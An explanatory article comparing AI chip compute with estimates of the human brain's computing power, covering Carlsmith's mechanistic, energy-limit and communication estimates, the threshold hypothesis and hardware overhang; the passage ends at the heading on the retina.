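# AI hardware compared with the human brain, and whether more computing power can make tasks suddenly easy

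## What is being compared, and what the threshold claim says

Comparisons between computers and the human brain express what a brain does in a unit engineers use for machines, most often arithmetic operations per second. They go back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a book published posthumously in 1958, he multiplied ten billion nerve cells by about 14 signals a second to get roughly 100 billion (10^11) bits per second. Joseph Carlsmith collected more than twenty later estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), and they differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Some authors, notably the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, used such figures to predict when AI would match people, arguing that capable software would follow once the hardware was cheap.

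That argument combines two questions. The first is about measurement, namely how the computing power of present hardware compares with that of a brain. The second is about cause, namely whether more computing power by itself lets machines do things they could not do before, and whether this happens suddenly. The questions are separate because a machine could do arithmetic faster than the brain for decades while nobody had a program that put the speed to use.

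### Operations, precision and peak speed

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures a rate. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a thousand seconds performs 10^18 FLOP.

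A 64-bit floating-point number carries about sixteen decimal digits, and a 16-bit one carries three or four. A multiplier circuit combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the numbers' length. With shorter numbers, designers can fit more multipliers into the same area and power budget, and each memory read fetches more numbers. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, about twice that on 8-bit numbers, and less than a tenth of it on 64-bit numbers. Newer chips add a 4-bit mode with an even higher peak. Makers advertise AI chips and scientific supercomputers at different precisions because neural networks tolerate coarse rounding and weather models do not. Comparisons can easily mix these precisions. For example, Carlsmith compares an Nvidia V100 chip at 10^14 FLOP/s with the Fugaku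 supercomputer at 4×10^17, but the chip's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and Fugaku's is for 64-bit.

The figures for Nvidia's chips are peak speeds, calculated by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by how often each can complete an operation. Fugaku's figure is the speed it reached on a standard test program, about four-fifths of its peak. Programs reach only part of the peak because the units idle whenever their data has not arrived. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) gives an example in which four-fifths of the data a program needs is already in the small, fast store next to the arithmetic units, and the remaining fifth has to come from main memory. If fetching that fifth takes more than five clock cycles, memory alone sets the program's speed, so faster arithmetic would change nothing.

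### Memory and the links between chips

Besides FLOP/s, a machine is limited by three things: memory capacity, which is how much data it can hold; memory bandwidth, which is how many bytes per second it can move between memory and the arithmetic units; and interconnect, the wiring that carries data from chip to chip. All three have improved much more slowly than arithmetic. *AI and Memory Wall* reports that over twenty years, peak compute rose 60,000-fold, main memory bandwidth 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold. The gap has kept widening on recent AI chips, though less dramatically. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that from Nvidia's A100 to its B200, 16-bit arithmetic speed rose about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold.

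These limits can be far apart for a language model. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the hardware limits on generating text, found that systems with a recent type of memory level off at about 750 tokens (word pieces) per second for a single user of Llama-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so 750 tokens per second require about 6×10^14 FLOP/s, less than the peak of one H100. But the machine must also read every parameter from memory for every token. At one byte per parameter, that is 3×10^14 bytes per second, about what ninety H100s can read together. Operators can put much of the unused computing power to work by serving many users at once, because the machine can then read the parameters once for all of them. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) describes delay, bandwidth and coordination between chips as the dominant constraint once a model is spread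 over many chips.

### Training a system and running it

Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. Inference compute is the FLOP the finished model uses when it runs. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that took about 10^19 FLOP to train and takes about 10^10 to classify one picture, a ratio of a billion. On a machine that sustained 10^14 FLOP/s, training would take 10^5 seconds, a little over a day, and the finished classifier could label 10,000 pictures per second.

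Estimates for the brain are rates, so they are most directly comparable to the computing power needed to run an AI system. To compare the brain with a training run, forecasters multiply the rate by the length of a human upbringing, about 10^9 seconds, and call the result lifetime compute. At 10^15 FLOP/s, this comes to 10^24 FLOP. Forecasters disagree about whether to count only upbringing as training, since this leaves out what evolution contributed.

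### What "the FLOP/s of the brain" could mean

The human brain contains around 10^11 neurons, cells that specialise in signalling, and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between them. A neuron receives signals mostly through branching fibres called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it produces a brief electrical impulse, or spike, which travels down a long fibre called the axon to the synapses at its far end. There the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the next cell. Neuroscientists summarise the size of that effect as the synapse's weight, and much of learning consists of changes in these weights. Most estimates of the brain's computing power start from the arrival of a spike at a synapse, which Carlsmith calls a "spike through synapse".

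Even rough figures make it plain that a brain and a chip do not line up on a single scale. Carlsmith compares the brain with the V100, which Nvidia introduced in 2017:

| | V100 chip | Human brain (estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3×10^10 bytes | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each storing about 5 bits or more |
| Communication over short distances | 10^12 bytes/s | 10^11 bytes/s |
| Communication over long distances | 3×10^11 bytes/s | 10^9 bytes/s |
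| Power | 300 watts | 20 watts |

The chip leads on communication, though the brain's figures come from a rough calculation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that Carlsmith did not vet. The brain is far ahead on memory: at one byte per synapse, holding its weights would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Carlsmith therefore explicitly idealises by assuming enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units in constant use, and he warns that his FLOP/s figures cannot be used to tell which actual computers would be sufficient.

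The FLOP/s figure has a deeper difficulty, which Carlsmith explains with an analogy. Suppose someone wants to build a brick bridge over a river and knows of only one bridge there, an old one. If the old bridge is brick, the number of bricks in it is enough, though a better design might use far fewer. If it is steel, asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to it has no clear answer until the questioner says what the equivalence is for. The brain is like the steel bridge, so the comparison needs a stated purpose. Carlsmith looks for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough, given the right software, to do any cognitive task a human brain can do. He judges tasks only by their inputs and outputs, so he leaves out consciousness, for instance.

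Other writers have meant other things, often without saying so. Some mean the computing power needed to run a program that works the way the brain does, which depends on how closely the program must resemble the brain. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with an old microprocessor running the video game Donkey Kong. Someone could copy its transistors, its logic gates or only its overall design, and each copy would need a different number of FLOP/s. Simulating a V100 transistor by transistor would take far more than the 10^14 FLOP/s that the V100 itself performs, so a count based on the finest parts of the brain may likewise overstate its capacity. Another possible meaning is the computing power needed to run the first human-level system that engineers build. That number is the most useful to forecasters, but neuroscience provides the least evidence about it.

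The amount of computing power that is enough for a task may be closer to the minimum than the bridge example suggests. Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to perform at least some tasks nearly as efficiently as possible, using most of its resources. If so, an estimate of how much is enough for those tasks would also be near the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

A brain-equivalent is an amount of hardware whose FLOP/s equals a stated estimate for one brain, so the term means little without the estimate. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that a system would need more than 10^21 below one in ten. A brain-equivalent is therefore one H100 at the lower figure and a million H100s at the higher one.

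### The threshold hypothesis

The threshold hypothesis is that existing algorithms become able to do many new tasks once computation reaches a certain scale. The brain is the only system known to do all these tasks, so its estimated computing power is a natural guess at where the threshold lies. The hypothesis would make little sense for programs that people write by hand, since a payroll program doesn't gain new abilities on a faster computer. But training in machine learning turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly, so a larger training run can produce a program that does different things. The hypothesis combines three claims, and each could be true without the others.

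Sufficiency is the claim that known algorithms are enough at scale. An experimenter could support it by taking a published method, enlarging only the model, the data and the compute, and getting a system that does tasks the small version failed. It would count against the claim if performance levelled off as compute grew and rose again only when somebody introduced a new method. The two effects are seldom this easy to separate in the historical record, because developers improve their algorithms while they buy more chips. Researchers often combine the two as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A method that reaches the old result with a tenth of the FLOP raises effective compute tenfold. This measure works for improvements that save compute, but it would hide the kind of invention that would refute sufficiency, one that achieved what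 the old method could not achieve with any amount of compute.

Sharpness is the claim that performance on a task jumps at a certain scale. Abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, usually with a sharp rise between, are called emergent abilities. Testing for them requires a series of models closely spaced in compute. If two models differ a thousandfold in compute and only the larger can do a task, performance may have risen steeply or gradually between them. Scoring also matters because a test that gives credit only for perfect answers can show a jump where one that gives partial credit shows steady gains. A steep rise within a narrow range of compute that persists when the scoring changes would support the claim, while a gradual rise across closely spaced models would count against it. Researchers also check whether the jump comes with a corresponding change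 in pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text.

Breadth is the claim that many tasks jump at about the same scale. Testing it requires running a wide set of tasks on one series of models. The claim would be supported if translation, arithmetic and programming all jumped within the same factor of ten in compute, but not if their thresholds were scattered over five or six orders of magnitude. The choice of tasks can mislead, because twenty tests that all depend on understanding written instructions may jump together for that reason alone.

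### Hardware overhang and the amount of warning

If sufficiency is false and AI still needs a new idea, chips will keep improving in the meantime, and there will be more hardware than the idea needs when it comes. This situation is called a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) says that as soon as one powerful system exists, many probably will, because their owners can switch existing machines to running them. If the software instead comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful systems will stay rare for a time.

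The term was in use by 2010, when Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave a talk on the subject at a philosophy conference in Munich. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, discussed the argument, common among AI forecasters, that cheap hardware will exceed the brain within several decades, software will follow within two more, and human-level AI will therefore arrive before 2060. Sandberg's account of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), identifies the step from hardware to software as the weak point. He observed that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He suggested that progress might depend on rare insights that had to come one after another, so that 10,000 researchers working for a year could not replace 1,000 working for ten. His observation about hardware carries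 less weight since the boom in large neural networks.

His conditional argument does not depend on it. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will run near the limit of what its builders can afford, leaving little spare capacity for more copies, and growth from there will be about as fast as hardware allows. If software is the bottleneck, the breakthrough will come later, when there is a large surplus of hardware, and the change can be abrupt. Sandberg concluded that a late but smooth arrival was hard to defend.

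Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wider audience. In his model, an AI system improves at a rate equal to the effort people and machines apply, divided by the system's resistance to improvement. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises his chapter as saying that hardware could make that resistance low, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. Readers in the guide's discussion objected that builders would have used cheap hardware to make up for poor software long before their system reached human level. One of them replied that the right algorithm might not work at all until it was complete, but conceded that this sudden success would itself need explaining.

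This is a good objection to the idea of a surplus for training, because a developer that trains each model on all the hardware it can afford has nothing in reserve for a much larger run. It applies less to running the trained model. Once training ended, the machine in the ResNet example could classify a billion pictures in the time the training took, and any developer whose model takes far more computing power to train than to run is in a similar position. Writers have used "overhang" for both situations and for others. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines it in terms of new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently. *Taboo “compute overhang”* finds no agreed meaning and suggests that the best candidate is how much developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

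How much warning people get before new abilities arrive depends on whether performance improves smoothly or jumps at thresholds. If known algorithms suffice and improve smoothly, forecasters can extend the curve to predict a date years ahead. If tasks have sharp thresholds at different levels of compute, the early jumps at least warn people that others may follow. If those thresholds coincide, test scores would give almost no warning, and forecasters would have to track hardware instead and know where the threshold was. Brain estimates range from 10^13 to 10^21 FLOP/s, which is too wide to locate it well. If the compute in use grew tenfold every two years, that range would spread the predicted date over sixteen years.

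An overhang that ends with a new idea is even harder to predict, because the idea would not show up beforehand in scores or chip counts. Sandberg feared that most societies would then be unprepared, with little time to make the systems safe, and that whoever was in the lead would have strong incentives to cut corners. He considered slowing the growth of hardware but doubted that anyone would want to.

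## Estimates from neurons, synapses and physical limits

Theoretical estimates of the brain's computing power convert physiological measurements, such as cell counts, firing rates and energy use, into amounts of arithmetic. Carlsmith gives the most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up what a computer would need to imitate the brain's working parts. The limit method calculates how much computation the brain's energy supply could support, and the communication method starts from how much the brain's cells transmit to one another. He also considers a functional method, which scales up from programs that do the job of one brain region and so depends more on running code than on theory.

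### Counting spikes at synapses

Simulating every molecule in the brain would take an impractical amount of computing power, so the mechanistic method requires deciding what to leave out. Under Carlsmith's rule, a process inside a cell matters to performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduced the signalling of every relevant cell would then do what the brain does, even if it ignored most of the chemistry. He divides the computing power needed into three parts: ordinary signalling between neurons, learning, and all the other ways cells influence each other.

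The calculation for ordinary signalling starts by multiplying the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by an assumed average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reaching synapses every second.

Carlsmith's estimate differs most from older ones in its firing rate. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several authors used rates of that order as an average. Nick Bostrom's 1998 figure of 10^17 operations per second, for example, comes from 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses each, 100 spikes a second and 5 bits per spike. Carlsmith thinks 100 is far too high, mainly because of the energy it would require. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated how much energy a spike uses in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and concluded that the energy available lets its neurons average only about 0.16 spikes a second. A rate of 1.8 would take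 more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but they tend to pick up active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may fire so rarely that recordings miss them. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted use averages of up to 10 spikes a second, which would raise the top of his range tenfold.

The low estimate for the arithmetic each spike requires is 1 FLOP, because in the simplest account a program only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. The addition doesn't need to be precise, since published estimates of how many different strengths a synapse can hold range from two to a few dozen. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be adequate.

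Real synapses release their chemicals only some of the time when a spike arrives, and the effect on the receiving cell builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per spike for that time course alone. Carlsmith therefore takes 100 FLOP as his high end, which leaves some margin above Sarpeshkar's figure. His range runs from 10^13 FLOP/s (10^13 spikes per second at 1 FLOP each) to 10^17 FLOP/s (10^15 spikes per second at 100 FLOP each).

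This result assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, even if hardly any neurons are firing. Carlsmith regards updating idle synapses as an engineering problem rather than something the brain's tasks require. If he is wrong, his estimate of the computation needed rises by a few orders of magnitude.

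### Firing decisions, learning and other signals

A program that models the brain also has to compute whether each neuron fires in response to its inputs. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a neuron's voltage changes all the time, so the program may have to recompute it a thousand times a second or more. A given synapse receives a spike about once a second at most. These differences roughly cancel out, so the computation for neurons may not be negligible next to that for synapses.

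The amount of computation needed for the decision depends on the model of the neuron. An artificial neural network unit, updated every 10 milliseconds at 1 FLOP per update, needs 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich's spiking model takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s in total. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations from the 1950s for the flow of charged atoms through a nerve cell's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s in total. Carlsmith uses a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s here too, because he thinks Hodgkin–Huxley is already more than is needed.

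Carlsmith has some evidence for this. Izhikevich's model reproduces the main firing patterns of real neurons with about a hundredth of the computation, and artificial networks do complex tasks with far simpler units. Simple models can also predict when real cells fire. One review he cites found that they predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the cortex's main excitatory cells. However, the experimenters injected current directly into the cell bodies of neurons in a dish, which bypasses whatever the dendrites do with their inputs. Even a model that predicts spikes well might miss what matters, which Carlsmith compares to predicting the volume and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

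Learning changes the weights themselves, and neuroscientists do not agree on how. Carlsmith allows another 1 to 100 FLOP for every spike through a synapse to cover it. Part of his reasoning is that many of the changes are slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks, so a program could use many FLOP on each such event without much effect on the total. Known learning rules also need fairly little computation. Hebbian rules, which adjust a synapse according to the activity of the cells on either side of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains most artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Energy use is consistent with this, since more than half of the cortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling.

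He still counts learning among his largest uncertainties. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may also tune its ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the cell membrane. The brain has far more ion channels than synapses, so an estimate based on ion channels would be much larger.

The brain's other signals raise a different issue. Several of them clearly affect behaviour, but Carlsmith doubts that they would add much to the bill:

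- Neuropeptides, large molecules that drift between cells, can change how a whole circuit behaves. A neuron may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of them, and the packet acts on groups of cells at once.
- Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but each uses only about 3% as much energy.
- The electric fields of active neurons shift the voltage of their neighbours by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a resting cell needs about 15 to fire.
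- Electrical synapses, which are direct channels between two cells, pass signals continuously. A program that updated them every millisecond would spend more on them than on chemical synapses unless they were about a thousand times rarer.

Carlsmith leaves out electrical synapses mostly because experts consider their role minor, which is weak evidence. His separate compute estimates add up to at most a few times the largest one, so the overall range stays at roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

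### How firm the range is

Carlsmith's main conclusion is a personal judgement that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough and that more than 10^21 is unlikely to be needed. He trained in philosophy, and he stresses that neuroscience has no consensus on the question. He talked to more than 30 experts but did not try to choose a representative sample, and he suspects that the way he found them favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

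Researchers also have little to check such a model against. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. He doesn't think a shortage of FLOP/s was the main obstacle. Researchers could not measure what each cell does with its inputs, and they did not know what task most circuits in larger brains perform. Without knowing the task, they cannot tell which details they can leave out of a model.

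Experts' estimates therefore depend a lot on where they start. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for proof that it needs more detail. Others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for proof that any of it can be left out. Carlsmith leans towards the first view, partly because he is asking how one should bet now rather than how neuroscientists should do their research.

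### Reasons to think the number is higher

The most concrete evidence for a much higher figure comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained a deep neural network to imitate one cortical neuron. They fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell and had the network predict the cell's voltage and its spikes to the nearest millisecond. The network needed seven layers with 128 channels each to match the cell model accurately. When they removed the cell model's NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the voltage already present, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

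Carlsmith estimated the FLOP/s needed to run the larger network, which performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per simulated millisecond. At two FLOP per step, that is 2×10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10^11 neurons it is 2×10^21 FLOP/s, which is twenty thousand times the top of his range.

There are good reasons to discount the figure. Beniaguev and colleagues present their network's size as an upper bound and expect that a smaller one could do the same work. They also matched the network to a simulated neuron, and nobody knows how closely the simulation matches a living cell, so the figure could be too high or too low. More fundamentally, predicting a system can take far more computation than the system could be used to perform. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but could not be used as one. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed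 avoiding this problem by training a single living neuron to classify handwritten digits, as a network the size of theirs can. Success would be very strong evidence for the high figure, but Christiano was very sceptical that the training would work.

The dispute is largely about dendrites. In the simplest models, dendrites only pass their inputs to the cell body. Real dendrites can also produce their own spikes, and in one set of recordings from living animals they did so five to ten times as often as the cell body. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Carlsmith's employer, argued that this must add only modestly to the computation because dendrites branch like a tree. For example, a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs at 1 FLOP each and then applies one threshold-like function at 10 FLOP uses 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each process 100 of the inputs in the same way first, the total rises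 only to 1,120. A tree cannot have more branching points than inputs, so the total can reach at most about eleven times the original.

The argument works if the program already processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate counts computation only when a spike arrives. If dendritic branches must be recomputed every millisecond whether or not a spike arrives, then having 100 or 1,000 of them per neuron could multiply his estimate a hundredfold or a thousandfold. He considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require.

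Timing has a similar effect. Some sensory systems, such as the one barn owls use to locate sounds, rely on timing differences of a millisecond or less between spikes. A program that has to preserve such differences everywhere needs short time steps, and the computation required grows in proportion to the number of steps.

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimate that copying a particular brain into a computer would take far more computing power as the level of detail increases. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives their estimates for the three levels that participants in their workshop found most plausible. A spiking neural network, which follows each neuron's spikes and connections, takes 10^18 FLOP/s. Electrophysiology, which adds the currents across the cells' membranes, takes 10^22 FLOP/s. The metabolome, which adds the concentrations of chemicals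 inside the cells, takes 10^25 FLOP/s. Their highest estimate is 10^43 FLOP/s, for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules.

These figures are rough. Carlsmith points out that the lowest of the three doesn't seem to fit the method used to derive it, since 10^15 elements at 10 FLOP each, updated a thousand times a second, would come to 10^19 FLOP per second. More importantly, an emulation is supposed to preserve an individual brain. A machine that only has to do the same tasks doesn't need to reproduce a person's chemistry, so the two higher levels are of little use for estimating how much computing power would be enough for it.

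### Reasons to think it is lower

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, also lists reasons why the tasks might require less than 10^13 FLOP/s. On balance, he finds these more convincing than the arguments for going above 10^17. He cautions that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computing power is enough than to show that less would not be enough.

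One reason is noise. Random events inside cells constantly shift the timing of spikes, yet people still think normally. In a large simulation by Izhikevich and the biologist Gerald Edelman, altering one spike among millions reorganised the whole network's firing within half a second. If the brain were that sensitive and its work depended on the exact pattern of spikes, the noise would stop it from working. The brain probably relies on coarser quantities, such as average firing rates, which a program could compute with fewer operations.

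Another is redundancy. Crabs and lobsters have a circuit of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles in a steady rhythm. When researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit, very different synapse strengths and cell properties produced nearly the same rhythm. A program that only had to supply the rhythm might not need to model neurons at all. Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, cautioned that its biological details help it switch smoothly between modes of operation, which most models fail to capture.

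Evolution also built the brain under constraints that engineers do not face. The brain's parts are slow, it has to grow from a single cell, its plan has to fit in a genome, and evolution could never scrap the design and start again. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gives sorting as an example of the waste this can cause. A computer sorts a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour because they have to use slow, general-purpose deliberate thought. The brain's FLOP/s, however one counts them, would be a poor guide to how much computation sorting requires.

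The counting method itself may also overestimate the brain's computing power. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, a chip with about 2×10^10 transistors that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick would give 2×10^19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times what the chip can do. It takes many transistors to make one multiplier, and it may likewise take many synapses to do one useful piece of the brain's work. We can't work out how many from the chip, since nobody knows what the brain's equivalent of a multiplier is.

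### The energy limit

Physics offers a check that does not depend on any model of the neuron. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. To erase a bit is to force a memory that could be in either of two states into one fixed state. The physical disorder that this removes from the memory has to go somewhere, and it leaves as heat. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to:

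1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0×10^-21 joules per bit

If the brain spent all of its 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, on erasing bits, with perfect efficiency, it could erase:

20 ÷ (3.0×10^-21) ≈ 7×10^21 bits per second

Sandberg gets 1.6×10^22 with the same method, but he uses 1.3×10^-21 joules per bit, less than half of what the formula gives at body temperature.

The real number of erasures is probably far smaller. Sandberg cites a theoretical study which found that a simple model neuron loses about one bit per spike. If each neuron spikes once per second, the whole brain would lose 10^11 bits per second, nearly eleven orders of magnitude below the limit.

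The 7×10^21 limit applies to bits erased per second, and the number of bits erased per arithmetic operation varies, so the limit does not set a maximum on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. An ordinary digital circuit erases many bits per operation. If it erased a hundred, 20 watts would be enough for only 7×10^19 FLOP/s. Reversible computing, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle perform operations without erasing anything, and then the limit would not restrict their number.

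A second gap lies between what the brain does and what a computer would need to do to copy it. A digital machine has to work out by arithmetic what a physical system does just by following its own laws. The brain runs on 20 watts, yet by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate a computer would need 10^43 FLOP/s to simulate its molecules one by one. The energy limit therefore caps the required FLOP/s only if some program can do the brain's tasks with no more operations than the number of erasures the brain has energy for. Carlsmith thinks this is likely, and some of the experts he consulted were quite confident of it, but he doesn't consider the method airtight.

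### Measuring communication instead

Large computers often spend more time and energy moving data than doing arithmetic, and the brain may too. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that at least a tenth of the brain's energy goes to communication. It also argues that communication is easier to measure than computation, because spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance messages, while nobody knows what should count as an operation.

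The unit is traversed edges per second (TEPS), which comes from a supercomputer test called Graph 500. The test builds a huge random network of points and links, and the machine starts at one point and follows links outwards until it has reached all the others. The score is the number of links it follows per second. The brain's equivalent of following a link is a spike crossing a synapse. AI Impacts multiplied 1.8 to 3.2×10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and got 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS. The best supercomputer in the November 2014 rankings scored 2.3×10^13, just above the low end of that range.

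The comparison assumes that following a link is equivalent to delivering a spike, and that the two networks are similar enough for their scores to be comparable. Points in the test network have about 32 links on average, while neurons have thousands. AI Impacts expects this to make only a small difference, since search time depends mainly on the total number of links.

To convert the result to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers and found that they reached a little under two billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If brains had the same ratio, a human brain would perform about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

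This estimate gives little independent support to the upper part of Carlsmith's range, because it starts from the same quantity he does, synapses times spikes per second. It adds only a conversion rate of about 500 FLOP for each spike through a synapse, which reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic and communication in the supercomputers of the time. Because arithmetic speed has grown much faster than the speed of memory and wiring, newer machines would probably have a higher ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS, which would raise the brain estimate even though nothing about the brain had changed. The TEPS figure is more useful unconverted, as a separate requirement that a brain-like program might place on its hardware. Carlsmith discusses communication estimates only briefly and has not vetted them.

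### A 2025 estimate of 86 petaFLOP/s and up

Researchers still publish much higher estimates. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate the human brain's computing power at between 86 petaFLOP/s (8.6×10^16) and 1.72 exaFLOP/s (1.72×10^18), and their second calculation gives 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s. They propose that neurons form small, spherically arranged groups that store information as repeating patterns of spikes, but most of the difference from Carlsmith comes from their input values.

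Their first calculation multiplies, as usual, the number of neurons (86 billion) by the additions per spike (1,000 to 10,000, or roughly one for each synapse that contributed to the spike) and the firing rate (1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second). Those rates are the fastest a neuron could possibly fire, because it cannot fire again for half to one millisecond after each spike. Even the bottom of their range, 86 petaFLOP/s, therefore assumes that every neuron fires at its maximum rate. A brain could not keep this up. At about 10^-10 joules per spike, a figure Sandberg reports, 86 billion neurons firing 1,000 times a second would use 8,600 watts. With an average rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same formula gives roughly 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s, which is what Carlsmith gets at 1 FLOP per spike.

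The second calculation starts from Ma and Guo's estimate that the brain could store 7.48×10^18 bytes. They assume it processes all of this every 50 milliseconds, using three 64-bit numbers per operation. The storage estimate requires neurons to distinguish moments one Planck time apart, about 5×10^-44 seconds, which physicists regard as the shortest meaningful interval. Even the most precise neurons are only known to time their spikes to within a millisecond or somewhat less. By Ma and Guo's formula, a single input carries 138 bits with a Planck-time clock but would carry only about 4 bits with a one-millisecond clock, close to what neuroscientists estimate the strength of a synapse can store.

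They also argue that Landauer's limit supports their result. At 128 bits per operation, 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s would require at least 2.37 watts, and the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communicating, so it would be 79% efficient. But every lower estimate would also fit within 3 watts. At 128 bits per operation, the limit doesn't rule out their figure, but it gives no reason to prefer it to one a thousand times smaller.

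### The estimates side by side

Nearly all the estimates up to about 10^18 multiply synapses by a firing rate, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Carlsmith says of the older ones that if the basic approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide. The higher figures come mainly from updating every part at every time step or from simulating more of the cell's physics, and no experiment has yet shown that the brain's tasks require either.

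| Estimate | FLOP/s | What it counts | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 | Spikes arriving at synapses, at 1 to 100 FLOP each | A synapse costs nothing between spikes |
| Carlsmith, firing decisions | 10^13 to 10^17 | A simple model of each neuron, updated every 0.1 to 10 milliseconds | Dendrites add little |
| AI Impacts, from TEPS | 10^16 to 3×10^17 | Spikes crossing synapses, converted at the ratio found in supercomputers | Brains balance arithmetic and communication as supercomputers do |
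| Ma and Guo, from spikes | 9×10^16 to 2×10^18 | Inputs added up for each spike | Every neuron fires at its maximum rate |
| Ma and Guo, from memory | 6×10^18 | Stored bits processed every 50 milliseconds | Neurons distinguish moments a Planck time apart |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10^18 | Neurons and synapses updated on a clock | Every synapse needs constant updating |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10^22 | Currents across cell membranes | Tasks depend on this level of detail |
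| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10^25 | Chemical concentrations inside cells | Tasks depend on this level of detail |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up by Carlsmith | 2×10^21 | A seven-layer network for each neuron | No much smaller network would do |
| Landauer limit at 20 watts | 7×10^21 bit erasures per second, not FLOP/s | The most bits the brain's energy could erase | Each required FLOP corresponds to at least one erased bit |

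## Estimates from running programs: vision, language and brain simulation

A working program can show how much arithmetic the task it performs requires, while counts of spikes and synapses only show how active a brain is. If a program recognises objects as well as a person does, the FLOP/s it runs on are enough for that task. Some researchers take a program that does part of the brain's work and scale its computing power up to the whole brain, which Carlsmith calls the functional method. Others simulate the neurons themselves and record what hardware that takes.

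### The retina

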